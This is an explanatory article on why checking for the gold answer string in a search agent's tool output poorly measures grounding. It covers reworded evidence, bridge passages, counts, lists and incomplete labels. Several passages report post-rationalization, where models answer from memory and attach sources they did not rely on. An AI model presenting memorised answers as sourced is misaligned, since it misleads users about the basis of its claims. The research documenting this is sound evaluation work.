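# Why exact string matching fails as a measure of grounding when retrieval agents face open-ended, unfamiliar questions

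## What does it mean to look for the gold answer in an agent's tool output?

A retrieval-grounded agent is a language model that calls search or other tools, reads the results, and should base its answer on them. Earlier retrieval systems mostly searched once and answered once. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) calls the newer kind a search agent. Its model searches over several steps, deciding when to search and rewriting its queries based on earlier results. A run is one complete attempt at a question, consisting of the agent's queries, the tool output (all the text the tools returned) and the final answer. The answer is grounded if the tool output supports it.

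Grounding matters because a correct answer from memory can look sourced. A model that already knows the answer can run a few searches, find a page that mentions it, and leave the reader thinking the answer came from that page. This is common. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports that one model, without any tools and with four attempts per question, solved 44.5% of BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard web-search questions.

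Reading every run by hand to see whether the answer is grounded takes a long time, so people who build agents often use a shortcut called the answer-string check. Benchmark questions come with a stored reference answer, the gold answer, and a few lines of code can search for it in the tool output. The run scores 1 if the words are there and 0 otherwise.

### One question from start to finish

Take a question that Lin (2005), in *Evaluation of Resources for Question Answering Evaluation*, uses as an illustration: what is the name of the volcano that destroyed Pompeii? The gold answer is "Vesuvius", and "Mt. Vesuvius" also counts. Suppose an agent searches for "volcano destroyed Pompeii". The search tool returns a news story which mentions that Mount Vesuvius erupted in A.D. 79 and buried Pompeii and Herculaneum. The agent replies "Mount Vesuvius". The check then goes through these steps:

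1. Put the gold answer and the tool output into lower case.
2. Strip punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the", and collapse extra spaces.
3. Slide the first accepted name along each returned text, word by word, looking for an identical sequence.
4. Return 1 at the first hit. If there is none, try the next accepted name, and return 0 when the names run out.

Here "vesuvius" turns up in the news story, the check returns 1, and 1 is the right verdict.

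As a formula, let $A$ be the set of accepted gold answers, $o_1, \dots, o_n$ the texts that the tools returned, and $c$ the clean-up that turns a text into a list of words. Then

$$\text{check} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c(a) \text{ is an unbroken stretch of } c(o_i) \text{ for some } a \in A \text{ and some } i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

This formula includes neither the question nor the agent's final answer. If the agent had read the same news story and replied "Etna", the check would still have returned 1.

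### Two implementations

DSPy, a Python library for building programs from language-model calls, includes the check as a function named `answer_passage_match`. It takes one or more accepted answers and a list of passages, and returns True if any passage contains any of the answers. In the documentation's example, the answer is "Eiffel Tower", the first passage is "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris.", and the result is True. The example includes no question, and the function does not need one.

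Clean-up is less standard than the steps above suggest. According to DSPy's *Metrics and evaluation*, gold answers are lower-cased and stripped of articles and punctuation, while passages go through a different cleaner that "preserves more text". That cleaner, which comes from Facebook Research code, lower-cases a passage and splits it into words but keeps each punctuation mark as a separate item. Taken literally, this means that a gold answer "Mt. Vesuvius" becomes "mt vesuvius" while the same name in a passage becomes "mt . vesuvius", so the two no longer match. The function's own description could also be read to mean that both sides lose their punctuation first. If the list of accepted names includes plain "Vesuvius", the passage still counts as a hit, but a benchmark that stored only the longer form could miss it.

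The second implementation comes from Contriever, a retriever, meaning a model that ranks passages by their relevance to a query. Its matching function, in code released by Facebook, lowercases both the gold answer and the passage and splits them into words, keeping punctuation and articles. It compares whole words, so "Iran" does not match "Tirana", as it would in a plain character search. A companion script, *evaluate_retrieved_passages.py*, finds the highest-ranked passage with a match for each question. If that passage is at rank 7, the question counts as a success for every cut-off from 7 upwards. The script then prints the percentage of questions that succeed within the top 5, 10, 20 and 100 passages.

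### Where the check came from

The check has two precedents. The older one is the question-answering contest that TREC, the Text REtrieval Conference of the US standards institute NIST, started in 1999. A system had to return a short answer string and the identifier of a document that supported it. Human assessors read both the answer and the document. Lin illustrates why with the question "Who was the first black heavyweight champion?" A system could return the correct answer, "Jack Johnson", with an article that compares Joe Louis with Johnson but never mentions that Johnson was first. Assessors labelled such a response "unsupported". From the second contest on, as TREC's *Question Answering Collections* explains, the organisers published both a strict score that counted unsupported answers as wrong and a lenient score that counted them as right.

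Human judgments do not carry over to new systems, because two systems rarely return exactly the same string. TREC therefore also released answer patterns, search expressions that match the acceptable forms of an answer. *Building a Question Answering Test Collection* (Voorhees and Tice, 2000) describes how to use them. Patterns made scoring automatic but did not check whether an answer was supported. TREC documented this main weakness before anyone applied the check to a language model. Its page does not distinguish between strict and lenient scores for runs scored by pattern, because patterns "cannot detect unsupported answers".

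The check also derives from a score for retrievers. *Reading Wikipedia to Answer Open-Domain Questions* (2017) tested its page retriever by counting the questions for which the text of an accepted answer appeared in at least one of the top five pages. Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020) made the same kind of score their main measure of retrieval in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*. Their retriever reached 78.4% on the top 20 passages for Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, compared with 59.1% for the standard keyword method. They define the score as the share of questions for which the retrieved set "contains a span that answers the question", but the results table reports passages that "contain the answer". The paper uses the two descriptions interchangeably, and for a short factual question they usually amount to the same thing, but most of the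 problems with the check come from the difference between them.

The score's name is also confusing. *Dense Text Retrieval based on Pretrained Language Models* (2022), a survey, notes that some papers call it Recall@k, and the Contriever script prints it as "R@k". In ordinary retrieval research, recall is the share of all relevant texts that a system finds. Here, a single passage containing the right string is enough for a full score, however many other facts the question needs.

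Grounding is harder to measure for an agent than for a retriever. A retriever answers one query with a ranked list, whereas an agent searches repeatedly, follows links and accumulates text. *Structured Linked Data as a Memory Layer for Agent-Orchestrated Retrieval* (2026) measured grounding for its single-search systems but not for its agents, because the set of documents to check against keeps changing during a run. It acknowledges that the agents' high accuracy may therefore come partly from the model's memory. The answer-string check avoids this problem by looking for the gold answer in all the text the tools returned. This takes little compute, but the extra text makes a chance match more likely.

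String tests for agents are still in use, though some start from the agent's answer instead of the gold answer. *AgentLTL* (2026), a framework for verifying what agents do with their tools, extracts every identifier, file path and number from the agent's answer and requires each to occur somewhere in the tool output. It scores correctness separately. This test at least checks what the agent wrote, and it suits *AgentLTL*'s task of locating functions and classes in Python code, where a name has to match exactly to be correct.

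### Four things that can come apart

A score of 1 on the check tempts people to conclude any of the following:

1. The final answer is correct.
2. The agent retrieved the evidence.
3. The evidence supports the answer.
4. The agent used the evidence, so that removing or altering it would have changed the answer.

Strictly, the check observes none of these. It observes a string in the tool output, and that is a stand-in for the second.

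Looking for the gold answer in tool output is a useful proxy because retrieval strongly affects whether an agent answers correctly. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) examined 366 questions on which some agents had retrieved the gold evidence and others had not. Agents that had the evidence answered correctly 73.8% of the time, compared with 2.2% for those that did not. Even with the evidence, agents still gave wrong answers about a quarter of the time.

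A page may count as "retrieved" because a search engine listed it, even if the agent never opened it. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) planted wrong hints in questions and examined the cases in which an agent followed the hint. For the model Qwen3.5 there were ten such cases. The gold page appeared in the search results in eight of them, but the agent opened it in only three. When the gold page is listed but not opened, the check returns 1 only if the gold answer happens to appear in the preview text or in some other document.

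A string match cannot establish that a text supports a claim. Lin found a newspaper article on winemaking in Campania that contains both "Pompeii" and "Vesuvius". The article describes vineyards near the ruins and grapes that grow in the volcanic soil. It does not answer the question about the eruption, but the check gives it a 1, the same score as the news story.

Use is the hardest of the four to detect, because it depends on what the agent would have done without the source. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) distinguish citations that support the answer from citations the model actually relied on, and found that the model had not relied on up to 57% of its citations. They call this post-rationalization, where the model settles on an answer and then attaches a source that fits. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization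 in RAG Citations*, added a control to an existing method and put the rate at roughly one citation in seven on Wikipedia-based questions. The gap between these figures suggests that the rate depends heavily on the set-up, but both are too large to ignore.

For search agents, *LiveBrowseComp* counted a piece of supporting evidence as used if it appeared in the model's reasoning or answer within the next three rounds. The rate was between 24.7% and 32.2% for the four models it reports on. This measure still only checks the text, and an agent can repeat a fact without relying on it. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) tested influence by withholding one decisive record, in 43 cases, from agents deciding whether to take an action. Their probability of acting fell by 37 to 45 percentage points, so the record did influence them, but they still acted in about half of the runs without it. A string check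 on a single run can't show how much a record influenced an agent, whatever clean-up rules it uses.

### The two errors

The check can make two kinds of error. Missed evidence is a score of 0 for a run whose tool output supports the answer. False credit is a score of 1 for a run whose tool output does not support the answer, or whose agent did not use that output. The table illustrates the cases with the Pompeii question and another of Lin's examples, "When did Lenin die?", whose gold answer is January 21, 1924.

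| | Tool output supports the answer, and the agent used it | Tool output does not support the answer, or the agent did not use it |
|---|---|---|
| **Check returns 1** | Correct credit. The news story on the eruption names Vesuvius, and the agent answers from it. | False credit. The winemaking article mentions Vesuvius, and the agent answers from memory. |
| **Check returns 0** | Missed evidence. An article dated Thursday, January 20, 1994 notes that Friday is the 70th anniversary of Lenin's death, and the agent works out the date. | Correct zero. No page names the volcano, and the agent answers from memory. |

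A 0 belongs in both columns when the tool output supports the gold answer in different words and the agent ignores it. The 0 is wrong as a measure of support, because the check missed the evidence, but correct as a measure of use. Anyone who reports an error rate for the check has to decide whether they are measuring support or use.

A little arithmetic shows what the errors do to an average. Let $G$ be the share of runs that belong in the left-hand column, $M$ the share in the missed-evidence cell, and $F$ the share in the false-credit cell. The average score is then

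$$S = G - M + F.$$

If $M$ and $F$ are both 10%, the average is exactly right even though one run in five has the wrong label. A difference in $S$ between two agents reflects grounding only if $F - M$ is the same for both.

### New kinds of question

The Pompeii question needs one fact and has one short answer. A multi-hop question needs several facts, and the agent often needs one of them to know what to search for next. For example, to find out who was Roman emperor when the volcano destroyed Pompeii, an agent may have to find the year before it can look up the emperor. A natural measure for such questions is evidence coverage, the share of the required facts that the agent has retrieved, which a single string match cannot provide. An open-ended question, such as which of the two buried towns would suit a family with one free day, has no single short correct answer.

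An out-of-distribution question differs in subject, source or answer type from the questions used to train the agent or validate the metric. If it differs from the training questions, the agent may perform worse, which changes $G$. If it differs from the validation questions, the check may make different mistakes even when the agent performs as well as before, which changes $M$ and $F$.

*LiveBrowseComp* tests unfamiliarity almost in isolation. Its 335 questions depend on facts published in the 90 days before its construction, so they are mostly beyond the models' memory. Agents with search scored 25 to 40 points lower on it than on BrowseComp, while human searchers needed about as much effort on both. Each question has exactly one short answer, so the answer format would not cause string matching to fail.

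Lin's study contains an example of the second. TREC compiled its answer patterns and lists of supporting documents from the contestants' responses. Lin took the best run of 2003, removed its contributions from the document list, and scored it again as if it were a new run. Its strict score fell from 0.649 to 0.446, which would have put it seventh. Only the scoring material had changed, but a researcher who saw just the two scores could easily have concluded that the system had got worse.

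## Why does the check miss evidence that is reworded or spread over several searches?

The check finds only wordings that were stored in advance, and web pages put the same fact in many other ways. The simplest case is an alias, a second name for the same thing. In an example from *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), the gold answer is "Federal Bureau of Investigation", and a page that uses only "the FBI" scores 0. A different date format can also prevent a match. For the question about Lenin's death, a page that gives the date as "21 January 1924" does not match the gold answer "January 21, 1924", because the clean-up removes the comma but doesn't reorder the words.

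A page can also be more or less precise than the gold answer. *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues, 2023) accepts both "1960" and "July 4, 1960" as answers to when the United States added the 50th star to its flag. If the benchmark stores the year, the check finds it inside the full date. If it stores the full date, a page with only the year scores 0. Paraphrases are harder to match. The same study treats "Typically, no" and "not required in all jurisdictions" as one answer, but the two phrases share no words, so matching them requires comparing their meaning.

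### How often wording matters

Most of the measurements concern answers rather than tool output. In 2023, Kamalloo and colleagues collected answers from 12 systems to 301 questions from Natural Questions. They scored the answers by exact match, which requires the whole answer to equal a gold answer after clean-up, and by human judgment. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that answered from memory, scored 12.6% by exact match and 71.4% by human judgment. The average gap across all 12 systems was 24 points.

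Of the 493 answers that humans accepted and exact match rejected, 50.3% expressed the gold answer in different words. Another 20.6% answered questions that had a list of acceptable answers, and 15.0% gave a different level of detail than the gold answer. In the other 14%, the benchmark had an ambiguous question or a wrong gold answer.

These figures overstate how much the answer-string check would miss. Exact match rejects "Michael Jordan returned to the NBA in 1995" when the gold answer is "1995", but the check searches for the gold answer within a longer text, so it would find "1995" there. About one in ten rejections was of this kind. A run's tool output also tends to include several pages on the same subject, any of which may contain the stored wording.

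*Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) used a method closer to the check, counting a chatbot's long answer as correct if it contained a gold answer anywhere. By this measure, Bing Chat, Microsoft's search-based chatbot, was correct on 65.4% of Natural Questions, compared with 79.9% according to human judges. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the figures were 81.6% and 89.6%. Searching for the gold answer within a longer text therefore removes some of the problem, but it still left a gap of 8 to 15 points for this system.

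String matching is still strict with newer agents. In *Can David Beat Goliath?*, Han, Jung and colleagues (2026) trained a small search agent and tested it on HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions each need two Wikipedia articles. The agent scored 24.8% by exact match and 40.6% when a language model judged whether its answers had the right meaning. The gold answers in their benchmarks average only 2.45 words, so even very short answers vary a lot in wording.

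This is more likely to spoil a comparison between systems when the systems write differently. In the 2023 data, the ranking by exact match correlated only weakly with the human ranking (0.23, where 1 means the same order). But Han and colleagues found that exact match and the model judge put their four training methods in the same order. The results probably differ because the 2023 study mixed systems that copy short phrases with a model that writes full sentences, so exact match rejected far more good answers from one system than from another.

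### What longer alias lists repair

An easy fix is to store more names for each answer. *What's in a Name?* (2021) took aliases from Freebase, a large knowledge base, and, for TriviaQA, from Wikipedia. For the gold answer "Sun Life Stadium", Freebase supplied "Joe Robbie Stadium", "Dolphins Stadium" and several other names the stadium has had. With the longer lists, exact match rose by 4.8 points on TriviaQA, where most answers are names of things, 1.5 on Natural Questions and 0.7 on SQuAD, whose questions people wrote while looking at a Wikipedia paragraph.

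The researchers in effect tested the check directly when they chose training examples. They searched the top 100 retrieved passages for an accepted answer and dropped every question without a match. Adding aliases raised the number of TriviaQA questions with a match by 7.7%, from 62,707 to 67,526, and raised the number on the other two benchmarks by about 1%. So with 100 passages to search, missing aliases hid the evidence for some questions, but not a large share.

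A longer alias list reduces missed evidence, but some of the new matches were wrong. The researchers read 50 newly matched passages from each benchmark and judged 48 correct for Natural Questions, 41 for TriviaQA and only 31 for SQuAD. One SQuAD question asks in which French city a torch relay started. The gold answer is "Paris", but the alias list added "France", so a passage about the relay passing through Switzerland and France counted as a match.

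Alias lists also work only for things that have names. Kamalloo and colleagues point out that a knowledge base is unlikely to have an entry for a number or a common phrase. Rules for numbers have a similar limit. *Progress-Aware Distillation for Mitigating Stagnation in Small Language Model Agents* (2026) gives fractions in place of decimals and unstated units as variations that are hard to list in full. TREC's answer patterns can cover many wordings at once and do better than alias lists. But when Kamalloo and colleagues scored seven newer systems with such patterns, the scores still averaged 9.9 points below human judgment, though the systems' ranking stayed the same except for two versions of InstructGPT. None of these lists covers an answer that the agent has to calculate.

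Some benchmark builders no longer require a gold document to contain the answer string. For *RIVO* (2026), annotators marked a document as gold if a reader could derive the answer from it, even if it only implied or paraphrased the answer. The rule comes from *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025), a version of BrowseComp with a fixed set of labelled documents. *BrowseComp-Plus* averages 6.1 evidence documents per question but only 2.9 gold ones. About half of the labelled evidence therefore helps an agent reach the answer without giving it in any wording, so the check would miss this evidence even with a list of aliases.

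### A passage that only supplies a name

*Bridge Evidence* (Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee, 2026) describes how such a document helps. An agent had to name the political party of the sixth governor of Hawaii, who had passed bills to help with global warming. Its first search returned a passage identifying Linda Lingle as the sixth governor, from 2002 to 2010. The passage does not mention her party, so the check would return 0 for it. But the agent needed her name for its next query, which returned a passage with the party.

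The example is imperfect because, elsewhere in the paper, the text the agent retrieves in its first step already describes Lingle as Hawaii's first Republican governor since 1962. The agent would therefore have had her party in its context before it searched again. The mechanism is still plausible, and the paper tests it on a much larger scale.

The test deletes documents and observes what changes. The researchers took 1,000 HotpotQA questions, keeping only those for which a plain keyword search had the needed articles among its first 50 results. The agent, based on the small open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, could search up to four times and read at most ten passages per search. For each passage it read, the researchers did the following:

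1. Keep the run exactly as it was up to that search.
2. Remove the one passage from the results.
3. Let the agent carry on from there, and compare the new run with the original.

They excluded single-turn runs because a passage in such a run has no later step to influence. This gave 23,322 observations, each for one passage at one step of one run.

The utility score combines three differences between the two runs. Let $\Delta_a$ be how much worse the final answer gets without the passage, measured by its word overlap with the gold answer. Let $\Delta_q$ be how much worse the next query does at ranking the needed documents near the top, and $\Delta_t$ the number of extra turns the agent takes. The first two ranged from −1 to 1 in the data and the third from −2 to 3. The score rescales each to run from 0 to 1 and adds them up:

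$$U = \frac{\Delta_a + 1}{2} + \frac{\Delta_q + 1}{2} + \frac{\Delta_t + 2}{5}$$

If removing a passage changes nothing, all three differences are zero and $U = 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.4 = 1.4$. Any passage that scores higher counts as useful to the run. This definition is generous, because a passage scores 1.6 even if the agent gives the same answer without it and only takes one more turn.

The researchers compared this score with the usual way of rating a passage. They gave a model the question and that one passage, without the search history, and measured whether its answer was better than its answer without any passage. The table gives the share of observations in each combination of the two ratings.

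| | Useful to the run | Not useful to the run |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps a reader who sees only this passage** | 1.1% | 2.2% |
| **Does not help that reader** | 35.7% | 61.0% |

The 35.7% are what the paper calls bridge evidence. The rank correlation between the two measures was −0.026, which is practically zero.

Only 7.5% of the observations contained the gold answer, but 36.8% were useful to the run. At least 29% of all observations were therefore useful even though they would fail the answer-string check.

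### How far to trust the numbers

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues acknowledge that the reader they used to judge single passages was very poor. Its answers had an average word overlap with the gold answer of 0.017 when it was given a passage and 0.012 when it was not. Many passages therefore count as useless only because this reader failed with or without them.

The measure is also badly skewed, since only 3.3% of observations helped the reader. If the two measures were independent, the bridge cell would be the share that did not help the reader times the share that helped the run, or $0.967 \times 0.3685 = 35.6\%$. The observed figure is 35.7%. The researchers themselves say that this figure mostly follows from the missing correlation and is not a second finding. The correlation result is also limited, because a measure that is almost always zero has little room to correlate with anything.

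A second version of the experiment is more convincing. It replaced the reader with two standard ranking methods, whose relevance scores are much more evenly spread. The bridge cell was then 27.2% and the correlation was −0.016. However, the researchers had to drop the 58.8% of observations on which the two methods disagreed, and those could well behave differently.

Some of the apparent usefulness is probably noise. On average, removing a passage made the final answer very slightly better. Any change to what an agent reads can change what it does next, so a passage can score as useful just because the original run happened to go better. All the numbers also come from one small model with one prompt.

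The idea that passages help by supplying names has better support. Names concentrated in a search's relevant documents appeared in the agent's next query 6.1% of the time, compared with 1.5% for names that appeared only in irrelevant documents. A follow-up prediction, that the useful names would come from bridge passages in particular, did not hold up on the full sample. So names from relevant documents steer the next search, but the exact share of passages that matter in this way is uncertain.

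### When the check covers the whole run

The check normally searches the tool output of the whole run, so the gold answer doesn't have to appear in every passage. In the Hawaii example, the later passage gives the party, so the check correctly returns 1.

The reply is correct but incomplete. *Bridge Evidence* rates passages one at a time and does not give an error rate for whole runs. The total evidence retrieved over a run is also a good predictor of success. In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, the amount of gold evidence retrieved accounted for 56 to 60% of each stronger agent's lead over a weaker one on the same questions. But that study counted labelled documents, not answer strings, and the difference matters when a question needs more than one fact.

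*Learning to Retrieve Reasoning Paths over Wikipedia Graph for Question Answering* (2019) measured how often the paragraphs retrieved for HotpotQA questions contained the answer string, how often they included at least one of the two paragraphs a question needs, and how often they included both. The retrieval methods are old and are not agents, but the string test covers everything each method retrieved, much as the check covers an agent's whole run.

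| Retrieval method | Answer string found | At least one needed paragraph | Both needed paragraphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 39.7% | 66.9% | 10.0% |
| Entity-centric search, which follows links between articles | 63.4% | 87.3% | 34.9% |
| Semantic Retrieval, the best earlier system | 77.9% | 93.2% | 63.9% |
| The paper's own method | 87.0% | 93.3% | 72.7% |

#### Partial progress

For at least 27% of the questions, keyword search returned a needed paragraph but no answer string. The check gives these searches a 0, the same score as a search that found nothing relevant. The 0 is technically correct because the tool output does not yet support the answer, but a developer who sees only the zeros can't tell an agent that found some of the evidence from one that found none.

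The loss can be large for agents too. Han and colleagues split the documents a question needs into bridge documents, which lead to the next search, and answer documents. On MuSiQue, whose questions need up to four facts, their agent retrieved 48.5% of the bridge documents but only 18.5% of the answer documents. A competing method, StepSearch, retrieved 28.1% and 11.9%, respectively. Their agent therefore leads by about 20 points on bridge documents but by under 7 on answer documents. A string check would mostly detect the smaller difference, while evidence coverage would detect both.

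Knowing how an agent got stuck also helps in fixing it. *DetouR* (Chen, Shi et al., 2026) describes an agent that was asked where Nancy Lincoln's husband was buried. Its first search returned Nancy Lincoln's page, which links to the page for her husband, Thomas Lincoln, but the agent looked into a man called Joseph Hanks instead. Agents often miss a page that is one link away. In tests of four agents on HotpotQA, 53 to 73% of the gold pages that an agent never retrieved were one link away from a page in its top three results.

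Other agents get stuck repeating earlier searches. Chen and colleagues found that about a quarter of follow-up searches nearly duplicated an earlier query. On HotpotQA, these searches found an average of 0.01 new gold pages each, compared with 0.11 for other searches. Overlooking links and repeating queries need different fixes, but an agent that fails to reach the answer for either reason scores 0.

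#### The link between facts

The check can also return 1 when part of the chain of evidence is missing. Suppose an agent finds a page that calls Linda Lingle a Republican but nothing that says she was the sixth governor of Hawaii. The tool output contains the answer string, "Republican", but does not establish that Lingle is the right person. In the 2019 results for keyword search, at least 30% of the questions had the answer string without both needed paragraphs. Better retrieval lowered this share, but it was still at least 14% for the paper's own method.

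Testing for the link means checking each needed document separately. *AgentHop* (Park, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) does this with 1,011 multiple-choice questions about computer science papers. The agent starts from one paper and follows citations to others. It gets credit for retrieval only if it opens at least one section of every paper the question needs, and a separate score records whether it then answers correctly. All 19 models tested got retrieval credit less often on questions that need two papers than on questions that need one. For Gemini-3 Pro, the most accurate of them, the rate fell from 86.8% to 75.2%.

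A single accuracy score can hide differences in how often agents find the evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were within one point of each other in overall accuracy, but on the two-paper questions Opus opened both papers 77.7% of the time and Sonnet only 60.0%. Opening a paper is still a loose test, since the agent may read the wrong section. When Park and colleagues required the agent to open a section with the relevant evidence in each paper, the rates dropped to 63.9% for Opus and 47.9% for Sonnet.

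## Why does it break down on questions that ask for a total, a list or a recommendation?

In the Hawaii example, the check can find the answer because some page states the governor's party. Many questions have no page that states the answer. For example, a question in *BrowseComp-Plus* could ask how many publications a researcher has, with "7" as the gold answer. The researcher's web page lists all seven publications but may not contain the figure 7. The check would then return 0, even though the page fully supports the answer because anyone can count the entries. *BrowseComp-Plus* gives this case as a reason for not defining gold documents by string matching.

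The same thing happens whenever an agent has to compare, add up, collect or choose from the evidence to produce an answer. The check searches the tool output for an answer that may not exist until the agent has processed that output.

Older benchmarks contain few such questions. For *MoNaCo*, Wolfson, Trivedi and colleagues (2025) asked crowd workers to write time-consuming questions that a particular kind of person, such as a history professor or an amateur chef, might want answered. In a sample of 200 questions, 38% needed an operation such as a sum, an average or a maximum, compared with 2.5% for both HotpotQA and Natural Questions. The workers were trying to write hard questions, so the share among everyday requests is probably lower.

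### Yes/no questions and comparisons

One question in MoNaCo is whether left-wing parties in Europe are more likely than right-wing parties to be headed by women. The evidence is spread over 719 Wikipedia pages, and the answer is a single word. A perfectly grounded run collects the parties, their politics and their leaders, but none of those pages needs to contain "yes". The check will therefore often return 0 if the gold answer is "yes", but almost always return 1 if it is "no", because nearly any long English text contains "no".

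Comparisons that name their options have a different problem, because the check can pass without evidence for the answer. Suppose the question is whether the Danube or the Rhine is longer, and the gold answer is "Danube". An agent that looks up both rivers will have both names in its tool output, so the check returns 1 whether the agent found both lengths or only a brochure for river cruises. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) puts yes/no questions and two-option questions in their own categories when it analyses how models guess correctly without evidence.

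A benchmark can instead check whether the agent retrieved the right passages. *A Reasoning-Focused Legal Retrieval Benchmark* (2025) does this for housing law questions that its builders converted to yes/no form. The conversion made some of the labelled passages irrelevant, so the paper reports an upper bound, which counts a question as a success if the system finds at least one labelled passage, and a lower bound, which requires all of them, up to ten.

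### Counts, sums and rankings

The following example is invented. A bakery gives its unsold loaves to a shelter, and someone asks how many it gave from Monday to Friday. The agent retrieves five records:

| Record | Loaves given |
|---|---|
| Monday | 14 |
| Tuesday | 9 |
| Wednesday | 21 |
| Thursday | 17 |
| Friday | 12 |

The agent adds these up and answers 73, which is the gold answer. No record contains "73", so the check returns 0 even though the agent had complete evidence and calculated correctly.

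Suppose Monday's record also gives the bakery's address, 73 Mill Road. The check finds "73" and returns 1, although the evidence for the total has not changed. It also returns 1 for an agent that retrieved only Monday's record.

| Run | Records retrieved | Address in the output | Evidence coverage | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | All five | No | 100% | 0 |
| B | All five | Yes | 100% | 1 |
| C | Monday only | Yes | 20% | 1 |

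Run C beats run A with a fifth of the evidence. How often such chance matches occur is a matter for the next section.

Questions that ask for the highest or lowest item cause the opposite error, because the check can pass when the agent has retrieved too little evidence. If the question is which day the bakery gave the most, the gold answer is "Wednesday", which appears in Wednesday's record. The check would pass on that record alone, but the agent can't know that 21 is the highest number without seeing the other four. One MoNaCo question asks which Nobel Prize category has the fewest Asian-born recipients. The evidence covers 871 pages, but any general page about the prizes names every category and would pass the check. If the question asks for the full order of the days, the check returns 0 unless a page lists them in that order.

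#### How newer benchmarks score the evidence

Recent benchmarks for such questions score the evidence and the answer separately. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregation Queries over Unstructured Text*, built 362 questions from 45 research papers, such as how many datasets researchers use for multi-hop question answering. They then added a large number of unrelated documents to make the evidence harder to find. Their evidence score is recall, the share of the labelled text chunks that a system retrieves and keeps. For the answer, they measure how far the system's count $\hat{y}$ is from the true count $y$:

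$$\text{count error} = \frac{|\hat{y} - y|}{y + \epsilon}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The table shows four of the systems, all running on GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model.

| System | Evidence recall | Average count error |
|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 0% | 1.77 |
| Simple one-step retrieval | 0.8% | 0.53 |
| HippoRAG, which builds a graph of the documents | 9.2% | 0.46 |
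| DFA, the paper's own agent | 21.1% | 0.86 |

DFA found 26 times as much evidence as simple retrieval, but its counts were further off. The error formula may partly explain this. Answering 0 gives an error of about 1, the most an undercount can produce, while the error from overcounting has no limit. If the true count is 6, answering 3 gives an error of 0.5 and answering 15 gives 1.5. A system that finds almost nothing and guesses a low number is therefore fairly safe from large errors. This makes the accuracy of a count a poor measure of whether the system found the evidence.

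Luo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Global Retrieval Augmented Generation*, ask for counts, extremes and rankings over about 2,000 résumés. Of their questions, 42.6% need more than 20 documents. They score the evidence by F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of retrieved documents that are relevant:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

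The score uses only the top 20 documents, so it depends partly on how many documents each question needs. If a question needs 50 documents, even a perfect set of 20 has a recall of 0.4 and an F1 of 0.57. If a question needs two documents and the system returns 20, the best possible F1 is 0.18.

Better retrieval did not always lead to better answers here either. With the smallest model, IRCoT, which alternates between reasoning and searching, scored 10.4 out of 100 for its documents and 1.5 for its answers. The paper's own method scored 6.6 and 2.5. These answer scores are too low to rank the two methods with much confidence, but they show that retrieving documents was far from enough to produce good answers.

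### Lists

How the check treats a list depends on how the benchmark stores it. The check accepts any member of the set $A$, which works for aliases because they all name the same thing. If the six items of a list are stored as separate members of $A$, a page that contains only one of them passes. If the benchmark stores the whole list as one string, the check returns 0 unless a page gives the same items in the same order.

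A stricter version of the check requires every item. Take the question of who Henry VIII's wives were, which has six names as its answer. If the tool output contains $m$ of them, the two rules and evidence coverage give these scores:

| Names found | Any item | Every item | Coverage, $m/6$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 17% |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 83% |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 100% |

The any-item rule gives the same score to an agent that found one wife and an agent that found all six. The every-item rule gives no credit for finding five. It also worsens the wording problem from the previous section, because every item has to match. Suppose a run has evidence for all six items, but the check has a 10% chance of missing each one because the page words it differently. If these misses are independent, the run passes only $0.9^6 = 53\%$ of the time.

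Coverage is more informative than either rule when the items are separate parts of the answer. *Evaluation of retrieval-based QA on QUEST-LOFT* (2025) gives partial credit on list questions, based on the share of gold answers whose document appears among the top results. Sometimes, though, the items are copies of the same evidence. *From Crawled to Published* (2025) tested its system on questions from *BrowseComp-Plus*, where the same answer typically appears in two documents and sometimes in as many as ten. Recall was 44% when the system had to retrieve every copy and 80% when one copy was enough. Its final answers were correct 79% of the time under either rule. The any-item rule suits these questions because one copy is enough to answer them, but it would be wrong for the question about Henry's wives.

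#### When the labels are incomplete

Measuring evidence coverage requires labeled evidence, and annotators rarely find all of it. Rassin, Fairstein and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating D-MERIT of Partial-annotation on Information Retrieval*, measured how much this distorts comparisons. For 1,196 list questions, such as one asking for the names of First World War camouflage artists, they tried to label every supporting passage in the introductions of Wikipedia articles and found an average of about 50 per question.

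They ranked 12 retrieval systems using all the labels, then ranked them again using just one labelled passage per question, and counted how many pairs of systems had swapped places.

| How they chose the one passage | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|
| At random | 3.2% |
| From the article with the most links to it | 15.1% |
| The shortest passage | 15.1% |
| The first relevant passage that a retrieval system found | 19.2% |
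| The longest passage | 22.8% |

Twelve systems make 66 pairs, so 15.1% means that ten pairs were in the wrong order. A random choice does little harm because it doesn't favour any system. But choosing at random requires finding most of the relevant passages first, so in practice annotators tend to label whatever a search tool returns. The choice of tool can greatly affect the ranking. QLD, a keyword-based system, ranked first when the passages came from BM25, a similar system that was left out of the ranking, but last when they came from the neural retriever DPR.

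The closer the systems being compared are, the more labels a benchmark needs. Labelling about 20% of the evidence brought the error down to around 10% when the systems differed very clearly, but almost all of the evidence had to be labelled to reach that error when the difference was not statistically significant.

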